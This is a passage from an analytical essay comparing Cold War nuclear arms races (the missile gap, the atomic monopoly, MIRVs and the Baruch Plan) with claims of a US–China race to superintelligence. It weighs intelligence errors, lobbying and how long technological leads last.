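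The Soviet Union made a similar mistake over biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

### When American forecasts were too low

By the early 1970s, many critics of the arms race believed that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and was really racing against itself. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had made his name at RAND by warning that American bombers were vulnerable, tested this belief in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He took 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the annual statements that defense secretaries made to Congress between 1962 and 1972. He chose these forecasts because the secretaries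 used them to justify their own programs, and he compared them with the forces the Soviet Union actually deployed.

Wohlstetter found that the secretaries had systematically forecast too few Soviet weapons, and for much longer than the missile gap, which lasted about three years. Even the missile gap was less of an overestimate than it seemed, because Americans had expected too many Soviet missiles that could reach the United States but too few that could reach Europe. By 1963 the two errors roughly canceled out. In his second article, Wohlstetter argued that the theory that Americans constantly overestimated Soviet forces had spread just as they began to regularly underestimate them.

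The Soviet intercontinental force grew from 10–25 launchers in September 1961 to 205–235 in mid-1964, according to a declassified estimate in the State Department archive. As late as 1965, McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as the American one. In October 1972 it had about 1,527 launchers, 45 percent more than the United States, according to a document released through The Black Vault.

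The buildup also casts doubt on Ellsberg's explanation for the small Soviet force of 1961. He thought Khrushchev had deliberately passed up his only chance of a disarming strike, which suggested that the Soviet Union was not bent on conquest as Hitler had been. In their September estimate, intelligence analysts instead attributed the small force to the first Soviet missile, which they thought was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. They believed Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better missile, but would still want several hundred. The analysts were right that the pause would end, though Ellsberg may also have been right that Khrushchev planned no surprise attack. The American buildup and the Soviet retreat over Cuba probably made the later Soviet buildup larger.

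Wohlstetter's evidence is weaker than it might seem, because many of the 51 forecasts covered the same few Soviet programs in successive years. Misjudging one missile could produce many low forecasts. He also counted missiles and bombers without measuring how good they were. In the 1970s many American strategists feared that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy most American missiles in their silos, which they called the "window of vulnerability". In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Podvig concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles and that the window never existed.

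American estimates were therefore sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the errors often suited the people making them. The Air Force overestimated the Soviet force when it wanted more missiles of its own. McNamara's forecasts were too low at a time when he was resisting demands for a larger American force.

Wohlstetter also questioned whether overestimates cause arms races. A government that expects an overwhelming threat may decide a response is hopeless. McNamara opposed a large missile defense, arguing that the Soviet Union could easily overwhelm it. By the same reasoning, an underestimate can encourage a government to start an ambitious program that would otherwise look futile. This is a fair objection to any general rule, but the overestimates did help the Air Force get more money in the late 1950s.

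### When racing on a guess makes sense

Leaders have to decide whether to race before they know what their rival is doing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is racing, *L* the loss from holding back when it is, and *C* the loss from racing when it is not. The expected loss is *pL* from holding back and (1 − *p*)*C* from racing, ignoring any loss from a race that turns out to be necessary. Racing is better when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

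If being left behind is twenty times as bad as racing needlessly, a state should race when it sees more than about a 5 percent chance that its rival is racing. In 1941 the danger was that Hitler would be the only one with atomic bombs, and nobody could rule that out. So Roosevelt's decision was reasonable even though it rested on a mistake, and it would not count as suboptimal arming in Glaser's sense.

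The same reasoning shows how valuable good intelligence can be. Suppose that *L* is 100, *C* is 10 and *p* is 20 percent. The average loss is then 20 from holding back and 8 from racing. A government that could learn the truth in time would avoid both losses, so it should be willing to pay up to 8 to find out, nearly the 10 that a needless race would cost.

Intelligence about a rival is useful only if the government is willing to change course. The United States kept building after it learned in 1944, and again in 1961, that it had overestimated a rival. By then it had other reasons to build, including the war with Japan and the prospect of a real Soviet buildup. The budgets of large organizations and the careers of their staff also depended on the programs.

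With AI, racing needlessly could do much more harm than wasting money. It could provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back, or leave too little time to make the technology safe. If a needless race would be as bad as being left behind, racing makes sense only when the rival is more likely than not to be racing.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. But he thinks the Chinese government does not seem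 to be pursuing such an advantage.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, that its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government's main aim was to use AI to move the economy away from low-cost exports.

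The government's plans fit this account. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but promises only to "explore development paths" toward it. Chips are so scarce that a state-led sprint would probably require pooling the country's computing power, and the government has not done this.

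Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. The state-owned Bank of China has promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, though for the whole AI supply chain, not AGI specifically.

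Other Chinese developers have much less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

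Even without a national sprint by China, Chinese companies could reach superintelligence soon after American ones. Dan Wang writes in a passage published by the Lowy Institute that they are "doggedly in pursuit" and will probably be able to follow closely if American companies succeed. He doubts that arriving first would bring a decisive advantage.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he warned that China was not "at all out of the game yet" and that the survival of the free world was at stake. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilized, which suggests he was describing a sprint he expected rather than one already under way.

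Public documents cannot rule out a secret program, and the Manhattan Project was secret. But a large program would need vast numbers of chips and would probably draw researchers away from public work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The best Chinese laboratories still publish their methods and give many of their models away. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that a race to AGI is under way. However, several of the writers who doubt that China is racing work together or rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

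On the evidence available in late 2026, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and their government wants a strong AI industry but is not organizing a sprint to superintelligence. That could change quickly. The Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles in 1961, and within ten years it had more than the United States.

### What chip sales suggest

American chip policy has not been consistent with an all-out race either. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the Trump administration decided in the summer of 2025 to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, which annoyed many national security experts. The administration later authorized sales of the more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of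 power within a few years would be unlikely to let its rival buy the computing power China lacked.

Some officials who supported the sales had a different idea of winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said victory meant the world running on American technology. He preferred Chinese companies to use American chips because he thought cutting them off would encourage China to make its own. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) interprets the H200 decision as a display of American power, since the United States still kept China from buying the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

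China's response was also odd for a country racing to build superintelligence. *China won't win the AI race* notes that Beijing at first turned down the H200, when a government in a hurry would have bought every chip it could. Chinese leaders seem to have cared more about building their own chip industry, which makes sense if they expect a long competition. Washington tightened controls in November 2026, which suggests that American policy is still unsettled.

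### Race talk as an argument against regulation

The missile gap helped the Air Force get bigger budgets, and the idea of a race with China can help AI companies get government contracts and avoid regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh studied this lobbying with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in 2026, and Transformer's article draws on their work. According to the article, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

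In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons. In 2025 industry lobbyists made the same argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed and the Senate rejected. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the *AI Action Plan*, including in a request for looser copyright rules. By the spring of 2026 a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favored the industry.

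Officials use the argument too. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not do what people intend. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but object to using that lead as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that the government applies to drugs, cars and power plants.

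Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects three assumptions behind the argument: that moving faster produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost safeguards would have. His case against the second is the least certain, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, and AI may be different. But people who oppose a rule because of China should at least estimate how much delay it would cause. If a safety test delayed each American release by two weeks while work on the next model continued, the delay would use up less than a tenth of a six-to-nine-month lead.

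A claim can be true even when it serves a company's interests, but companies draw opposite conclusions from the race with China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants tighter controls on chips to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Officials therefore need their own evidence about what China is doing, as they did in 1961.

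### How a mistaken belief can start a race

In a trust dilemma, where both countries most want shared restraint, a false report alone can start a race. With the payoffs used earlier, each country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Suppose both put that chance at 60 percent, so both hold back. A false report then lowers country A's estimate to 40 percent, and A starts to race. B sees this and races too. Each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4, and A's leaders may conclude that the report was right.

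Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", one that comes true because people act on it. There are early signs of this between the United States and China. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage of its own, possibly over Taiwan, and both sides escalate their measures. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 complained that the opening line of the *AI Action Plan*, about a race for "global dominance", had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

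A false belief does less harm if the rival would have raced anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, China would race regardless of what it thought the United States was doing, so what Americans said would make little difference. Exaggeration is therefore most worrying for those who think Chinese leaders would prefer to hold back if they could trust the United States to do the same.

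## Technological leads and how long they lasted

The superpowers usually matched each other's major new weapons within five years. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) lists the technical leads the United States won, from the hydrogen bomb to smaller warheads and more accurate missiles, and finds that the Soviet Union eventually matched them all. The net benefit of being first was what a country could gain before its rival caught up, minus any harm it suffered once the rival had the weapon too.

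| Weapon | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (test) | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Full hydrogen bomb (test) | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile (full-range flight) | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Missiles with separately aimed warheads (in service) | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | 4 to 5 years |

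Some leads in quality lasted longer. American submarines, for example, stayed much quieter than Soviet ones into the 1980s.

### What the atomic monopoly achieved

For most of its four years as the only nuclear power, the United States had very few bombs. It had 9 at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948, according to The Past's *The ultimate arms race*. In early 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission probably had parts for about seven bombs, but none was fully assembled. The stockpile reached 299 only in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

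American planners doubted that so few bombs could win a war. In May 1949 a military committee expected an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but not to break the public's will to fight, which might even grow stronger (Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, 2000). The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a war plan that December. David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* says the planners expected to lose most of Western Europe and then fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, as the Allies had done in the Second World War. The Soviet army could therefore hold Western Europe hostage even without a Soviet bomb.

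The monopoly did not weaken Stalin's control of Eastern Europe. American officials hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more flexible at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, but the diplomats became more stubborn because Stalin thought any concession would look weak and invite more pressure. He called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Czechoslovakia's communists seized full control of their country in February 1948, when only the United States had the bomb.

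Truman came closest to using the monopoly as a threat during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. In July 1948 he sent B-29s, the type of bomber used at Hiroshima, to Europe, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The same month he refused the armed forces' request for custody of the bombs, which a civilian commission held. Wellerstein (2025) recounts the meeting about the request, where Truman told officials that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The Army secretary complained that spending 98 percent of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

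Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949, after American and British aircraft had kept the city supplied for almost a year. He had never tried to shoot them down, and the American atomic bomb may be one reason. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise. It is hard to say how much of his caution came from the bomb, since the Soviet Union had just lost about 27 million people and he did not want another big war.

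The bomb also gave American leaders the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. This large benefit came from having the bomb, not from being the only country to have it, since the promise outlasted the monopoly. In April 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, conceded that the country's atomic strength was "not sufficient by itself" to improve its position in the Cold War.

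Losing the monopoly could still have harmed the United States if the Soviet bomb had emboldened Stalin. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, he agreed to support a North Korean invasion of the South, which he had forbidden in September. Holloway doubts that the bomb explains the change. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only about three bombs by the end of 1949, and Stalin pointed to the communist victory in China, which let Chinese leaders give Korea more attention.

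The American advantage was probably greatest several years after the monopoly ended. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) describes a study from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov. Its researchers concluded that the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war, but that by 1957 its hydrogen bombs could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. By then Soviet bombs could have devastated America's allies in Europe, and President Eisenhower believed that even the side that attacked first might destroy itself.

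### Proposals for preventive war

A country that knows its monopoly will end has a reason to attack while it lasts. Gentile found that several senior Americans made this argument between 1945 and 1950. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air Force's war college, taught that destroying an enemy's bombers before they took off was a form of defense. In 1947 a board that had studied atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended changing the legal definition of aggression so that a president could strike first. The Joint Chiefs sent the recommendation to Truman and marked the relevant paragraphs because the decision was political. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the country should be willing to accept "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

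None of this became policy. Truman later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Most Americans believed their country should not start wars, and nobody could say exactly what would justify an attack, or whether it was enough for Soviet leaders to predict the end of capitalism or build a bomb. In 1950, the head of the Air Force removed Anderson from his post for recommending preventive war to a reporter.

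Restraint probably served the American interest too. The military's own studies implied that an attack would fail to defeat the Soviet Union and that the United States would lose most of Western Europe, at least for a few years. Even after a victory, the United States could have prevented a Soviet bomb only by occupying the largest country in the world or threatening it with further attacks indefinitely.

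### Espionage and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told Holloway that his team had copied it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

Estimates of how much time spies saved the Soviet bomb program are fairly modest. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that the physicist Georgy Flerov, who had urged Stalin to start the program, thought they saved one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years. A book review published by the CIA, however, calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration of the Manhattan Project. Both views can be right, since Soviet scientists tested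 a stolen design in 1949 but could have produced another one a little later.

Soviet physicists had been close behind from the start. In 1941, without help from spies, Khariton and a colleague calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow that October, but nobody acted on it for months. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report to mislead him. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books, pointed out that the Soviet crash program then took about four years, roughly as long as the American one, even though the war had devastated the country.

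Uranium was a bigger obstacle for the Soviet Union than bomb design. General Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's supply of uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union did not yet know where to find enough, but its prospectors soon discovered large deposits in East Germany. Soviet investigators had also found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which saved the program about a year, possibly as much time as Fuchs's espionage saved. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

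Without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951. The extra time would have made little difference unless Truman had then been willing to do something he had refused to do in the previous four years.

### How multiple warheads turned against the United States

Early intercontinental missiles carried one warhead each. In the 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and release them one at a time toward different targets. The Air Force put the first MIRVs into service in June 1970 on the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. The Navy followed in 1971 with the Poseidon, a submarine missile that usually carried about ten.

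MIRVs can make it profitable to strike first. Suppose each missile carries *m* warheads, the attacker aims *n* of them at each enemy silo, and each warhead has a chance *k* of destroying its target. On average, every missile the attacker fires destroys (*m*/*n*) × [1 − (1 − *k*)^*n*] enemy missiles. With two warheads per silo and a 90 percent chance of success for each, the results are:

| Warheads on each missile | Enemy missiles destroyed per missile fired |
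|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 |

An attacker that must use two single-warhead missiles to destroy each enemy missile disarms itself faster than its enemy. With ten warheads on each missile, it can destroy 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep the rest. Even if each warhead has only a 50 percent chance of success, each ten-warhead missile destroys almost four others on average. Silos also become more tempting targets, because destroying one can now eliminate ten enemy warheads. This calculation applies only to missiles whose positions the attacker knows, and MIRVs don't help it find submarines.

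In the summer of 1969, before the United States had deployed any MIRVs, a congressional subcommittee heard 15 witnesses on the subject. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) contains its findings. Supporters and opponents of MIRVs both warned that the Soviet Union would gain the advantage if both countries adopted them fully. The United States led in the technology, but Soviet missiles were much larger and could carry more or heavier warheads.

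The Defense Department argued that the country needed MIRVs to preserve its ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union was building a missile defense around Moscow, and one large defensive explosion in space might destroy several warheads traveling close together. MIRVs could approach from farther apart and exhaust the defenders' interceptors. John Foster, the department's head of research, said American MIRVs were too small to threaten Soviet silos. But other defense officials had talked about making the Poseidon missile accurate enough to hit hardened targets, and several witnesses thought Soviet leaders would see this as preparation for a first strike.

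Critics replied that existing American missiles could already overwhelm any defense the Soviet Union was likely to build. If that changed, the United States would have time to build more submarines or protect its silos better. The critics also worried about verification, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile.

Officials also disagreed about what the Soviet Union already had. It was testing a very large missile, the SS-9, with three warheads. Some Pentagon officials considered this equivalent to a MIRV, although many intelligence analysts thought the warheads could not be aimed separately. According to the Stimson Center, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators in 1972 that he had "never gotten into the semantics". The analysts were right, and the Soviet Union did not test a true MIRV until 1973.

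### Why the first arms talks left MIRVs alone

A ban on MIRVs had to come before the two countries finished testing them. Each could watch the other's test flights from a distance, but once one country's MIRV worked reliably, the other would have to assume it was in service. The American tests were due to end in June 1970. The subcommittee urged the government to make a freeze a high priority in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969, and 113 members of the House of Representatives supported resolutions calling for one.

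The Nixon administration proposed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, but on terms it expected Moscow to refuse. *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), by arms control expert Michael Krepon, lists among them on-site inspection of Soviet air defense missiles, limits on improving those missiles, and the removal of early warning radars. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later acknowledged that the proposal had the advantage of making the administration appear to favor broad limits. The Soviet Union countered with a ban on producing and deploying MIRVs that still allowed testing, so its engineers could have caught up while American missiles sat in storage.

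The American lead made a ban harder to agree on because it gave Washington a reason to keep its advantage and Moscow a reason not to accept permanent inferiority. Kissinger joked to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that it was clever of him to propose banning something only the Americans had.

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements, which strictly limited missile defenses but not MIRVs. The limits on defenses removed most of the original reason for building MIRVs, but according to Arms Control Wonk (2016), the arms race did not slow down.

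Soviet MIRVs entered service about three years later, on missiles that included the SS-18, which could carry up to ten warheads. American officials began to worry about their own silos because about 200 large, accurate Soviet missiles could in theory destroy the American land-based force in a surprise attack, according to a Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office. In response, the Air Force planned in 1979 to shuttle 200 new missiles, called MX, among 4,600 shelters spread over 40,000 square miles of Nevada and Utah. President Reagan abandoned the shelters in 1981, and the Air Force eventually put 50 of the missiles in old silos, where they were no safer than the ones they replaced. Podvig found that American officials had probably overestimated the accuracy of the Soviet missiles, so the silos were probably less vulnerable than they had feared.

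In 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully." In 1979 he told senators that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs. His regret was not quite candid, because he had understood the main problem at the time. In July 1970 he explained to Nixon in a memo that American silos would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union followed with its own MIRVs.

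Kissinger also had a serious defense of the decision. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 long-range missiles a year, while the Vietnam War had left the United States with little money or public support for a matching buildup. Putting more warheads on existing missiles was a cheaper way to keep up. It also strengthened the American ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, since a single submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles could attack about 160 targets. The Soviet Union might also have developed MIRVs regardless of what the United States did.

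These were good reasons for wanting MIRVs in 1970, but they depended on the Soviet Union taking a long time to catch up. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* concludes that Nixon and Kissinger gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged the speed of the Soviet program. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger at the time, later judged that leaving MIRVs unlimited had harmed American security. A ban on testing would probably have served the United States better. But Moscow might not have accepted one, and the administration never made an offer that would have settled the question.

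### The claim that superintelligence would be different

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence argue that a lead in it would not fade as earlier technological leads did. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would "give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make about a decade of progress in a year or less. A lead of a year or two would then be worth decades of ordinary military progress. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition routed a large Iraqi army with older technology.

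Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead gives developers time to make their systems safe. Suppose American developers find that their newest system behaves dangerously and need six months to fix it. If they are two years ahead of China, they can stop to fix it and still finish first, but if they are only two months ahead, they must either release a dangerous system or let China pass them. On this view, close races are the most dangerous, so a country that cares about safety should try to get far ahead.

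Dario Amodei made a related argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to keep advanced chips from its rivals, build powerful AI first and use it to gain military superiority. The coalition would then share AI's benefits with countries that agreed not to compete with it. The goal was an "eternal 1991", in which the United States would permanently keep the position it had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

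In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei was more cautious about how long a lead would last. He wrote that the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful AI, and that it was unclear whether this would continue. But he thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. In January 2026 he added that democracies should not use AI for defense in ways that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. Aschenbrenner has founded an investment fund, named after his essay, that bets on rapid AI progress.

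The two arguments for a lead conflict, because a country cannot use the same months both to make its AI safe and to gain military superiority. If the United States is seven months ahead and pauses for four to work on safety, it has three left to turn its lead into military superiority. A government that wants both needs a much longer lead than it would need for either alone, and it has to use that lead more boldly than Truman used the atomic monopoly.

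### Why nuclear retaliation might survive

James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from mutual vulnerability. It would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed virtually all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. Without one of these, the leader could have a far stronger army and economy and still be unable to conquer its rival. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. They have also allowed it to ignore decades of American demands to disarm.

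A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. If the rival has 300 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per launcher, the chance that at least one survives is about one in four. Fearon adds that the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders could not reliably know these odds, however intelligent the system that estimated them. The rival could also make the task harder by adding decoys or moving its weapons at random.

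He considers a perfect defense even less likely because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. Russia has responded to American missile defenses by developing the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. A desperate country could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities. These countermeasures would create new dangers, but like the Soviet plans for defeating Star Wars, they would probably cost less than the defense.

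Fearon is less sure about cyberattacks. A superintelligent system might disable a rival's command network, so that its missiles survived but nobody could order their launch. The independence assumption would then fail in the attacker's favor, because one flaw could stop all 300 launchers at once. Fearon expects such an attack to work only temporarily, and he thinks nuclear states can protect themselves by isolating their command systems from outside networks and using codes that exist only on paper. But a country that waited to take these steps until its rival had superintelligence might be too late.

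His argument also depends on superintelligence having limits. He admits he has no answer to a system that could brainwash a country's leaders or the officers who control its weapons. But he points out that racing would make little sense in that case either, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

If Fearon is right, being first could still help in a limited war over a place such as Taiwan, at least until the opponent adapted. But he suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country best uses AI to improve its arms industry. China has much more manufacturing capacity than the United States, so it could gain more from copied AI than the country that invented it, just as the Soviet Union could fit more MIRVs on its larger missiles.

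### How long an AI lead would last

Theft could end a lead in AI faster than it ended the atomic monopoly. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the country still needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who stole a trained AI model would have the finished product, because the model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

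China would still need chips to run a stolen model. With about a seventh of the American computing capacity, it could run roughly a seventh as many copies. American export controls on chips may also last longer than Groves's control of uranium, because advanced chips, unlike uranium, cannot be found by prospecting. But a stolen model could help Chinese engineers design better chips, and even a seventh of the American capacity might be enough to restore a threatened nuclear deterrent.

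Chinese companies have stayed within six to nine months of the leaders without any known theft of a leading model's weights. ChinaTalk estimates that they would trail by little more than a year even without distillation and other ways of following the leader. That gap would still be far shorter than the four-year atomic monopoly.

Whether a short lead can be decisive depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every seven months and China follows the same path seven months behind. American AI is then twice as capable as Chinese AI. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same seven-month lead makes American AI 2^7, or 128, times as capable. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that rivals can keep up with gradual progress and that a decisive advantage requires an extremely rapid leap.

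The leader must also turn its AI into working weapons before the rival catches up. The Manhattan Project took 45 months from Roosevelt's approval to the first test. A country with a seven-month lead would have to work more than six times as fast to complete a comparable project in time. It would then have only a few of the new weapons, as Truman did in 1946. Aschenbrenner's case requires that AI speed up factories, testing and military training as well as research, or that the leader can win through cyberattacks that need little new hardware. Fearon assumes that these physical and organizational steps will stay slow, which would give a rival time to respond.

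Both assumptions are uncertain, but skeptics have more evidence for theirs so far. AI has greatly sped up programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. No one has yet shown that AI can build and field a major weapon in a few months. A government that relies on a decisive advantage is betting that its AI will be able to do this before a rival copies or matches it.

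## What restraint achieved and where it failed

The superpowers sometimes agreed, or decided unilaterally, not to build, test or deploy weapons they could have had. This restraint worked best when each side could see what the other was doing and neither gave up much that it needed.

| Case | Concession | Rival's response | Cheating | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American bombs, in the last stage only | Rejected it | No agreement to break | None |
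| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | Stopped for almost three years | None found, but Soviet officials secretly prepared to resume | Less fallout |
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Signed and complied | Minor leaks from both sides' underground tests | Less fallout, and a harder path to the bomb for other countries |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | The whole American arsenal | Signed a ban and secretly broke it | Suspected by 1980, admitted in 1992 | Savings for the United States at little military cost |
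| Missile defense treaty, 1972 | Nationwide defenses | Signed and mostly complied | One illegal radar, found in 1983 | A more secure second strike for both |
| Reciprocal cuts, 1991 | Most short-range nuclear weapons | Announced similar cuts within eight days | Unclear, because nobody inspected | Fewer weapons at risk of theft |

The hydrogen bomb is missing from the table because neither side ever offered to forgo it.

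### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control. State Department consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had drafted the original plan. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread the plants among several countries, so no country would be left helpless if the arrangement collapsed.

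Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, made it tougher. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that he wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining strengths were the secrecy of its uranium resources and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to proceed.

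Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. They would consider how to make sure everyone complied only after that, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. Each country would punish its own violators. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have had to disarm before inspections began.

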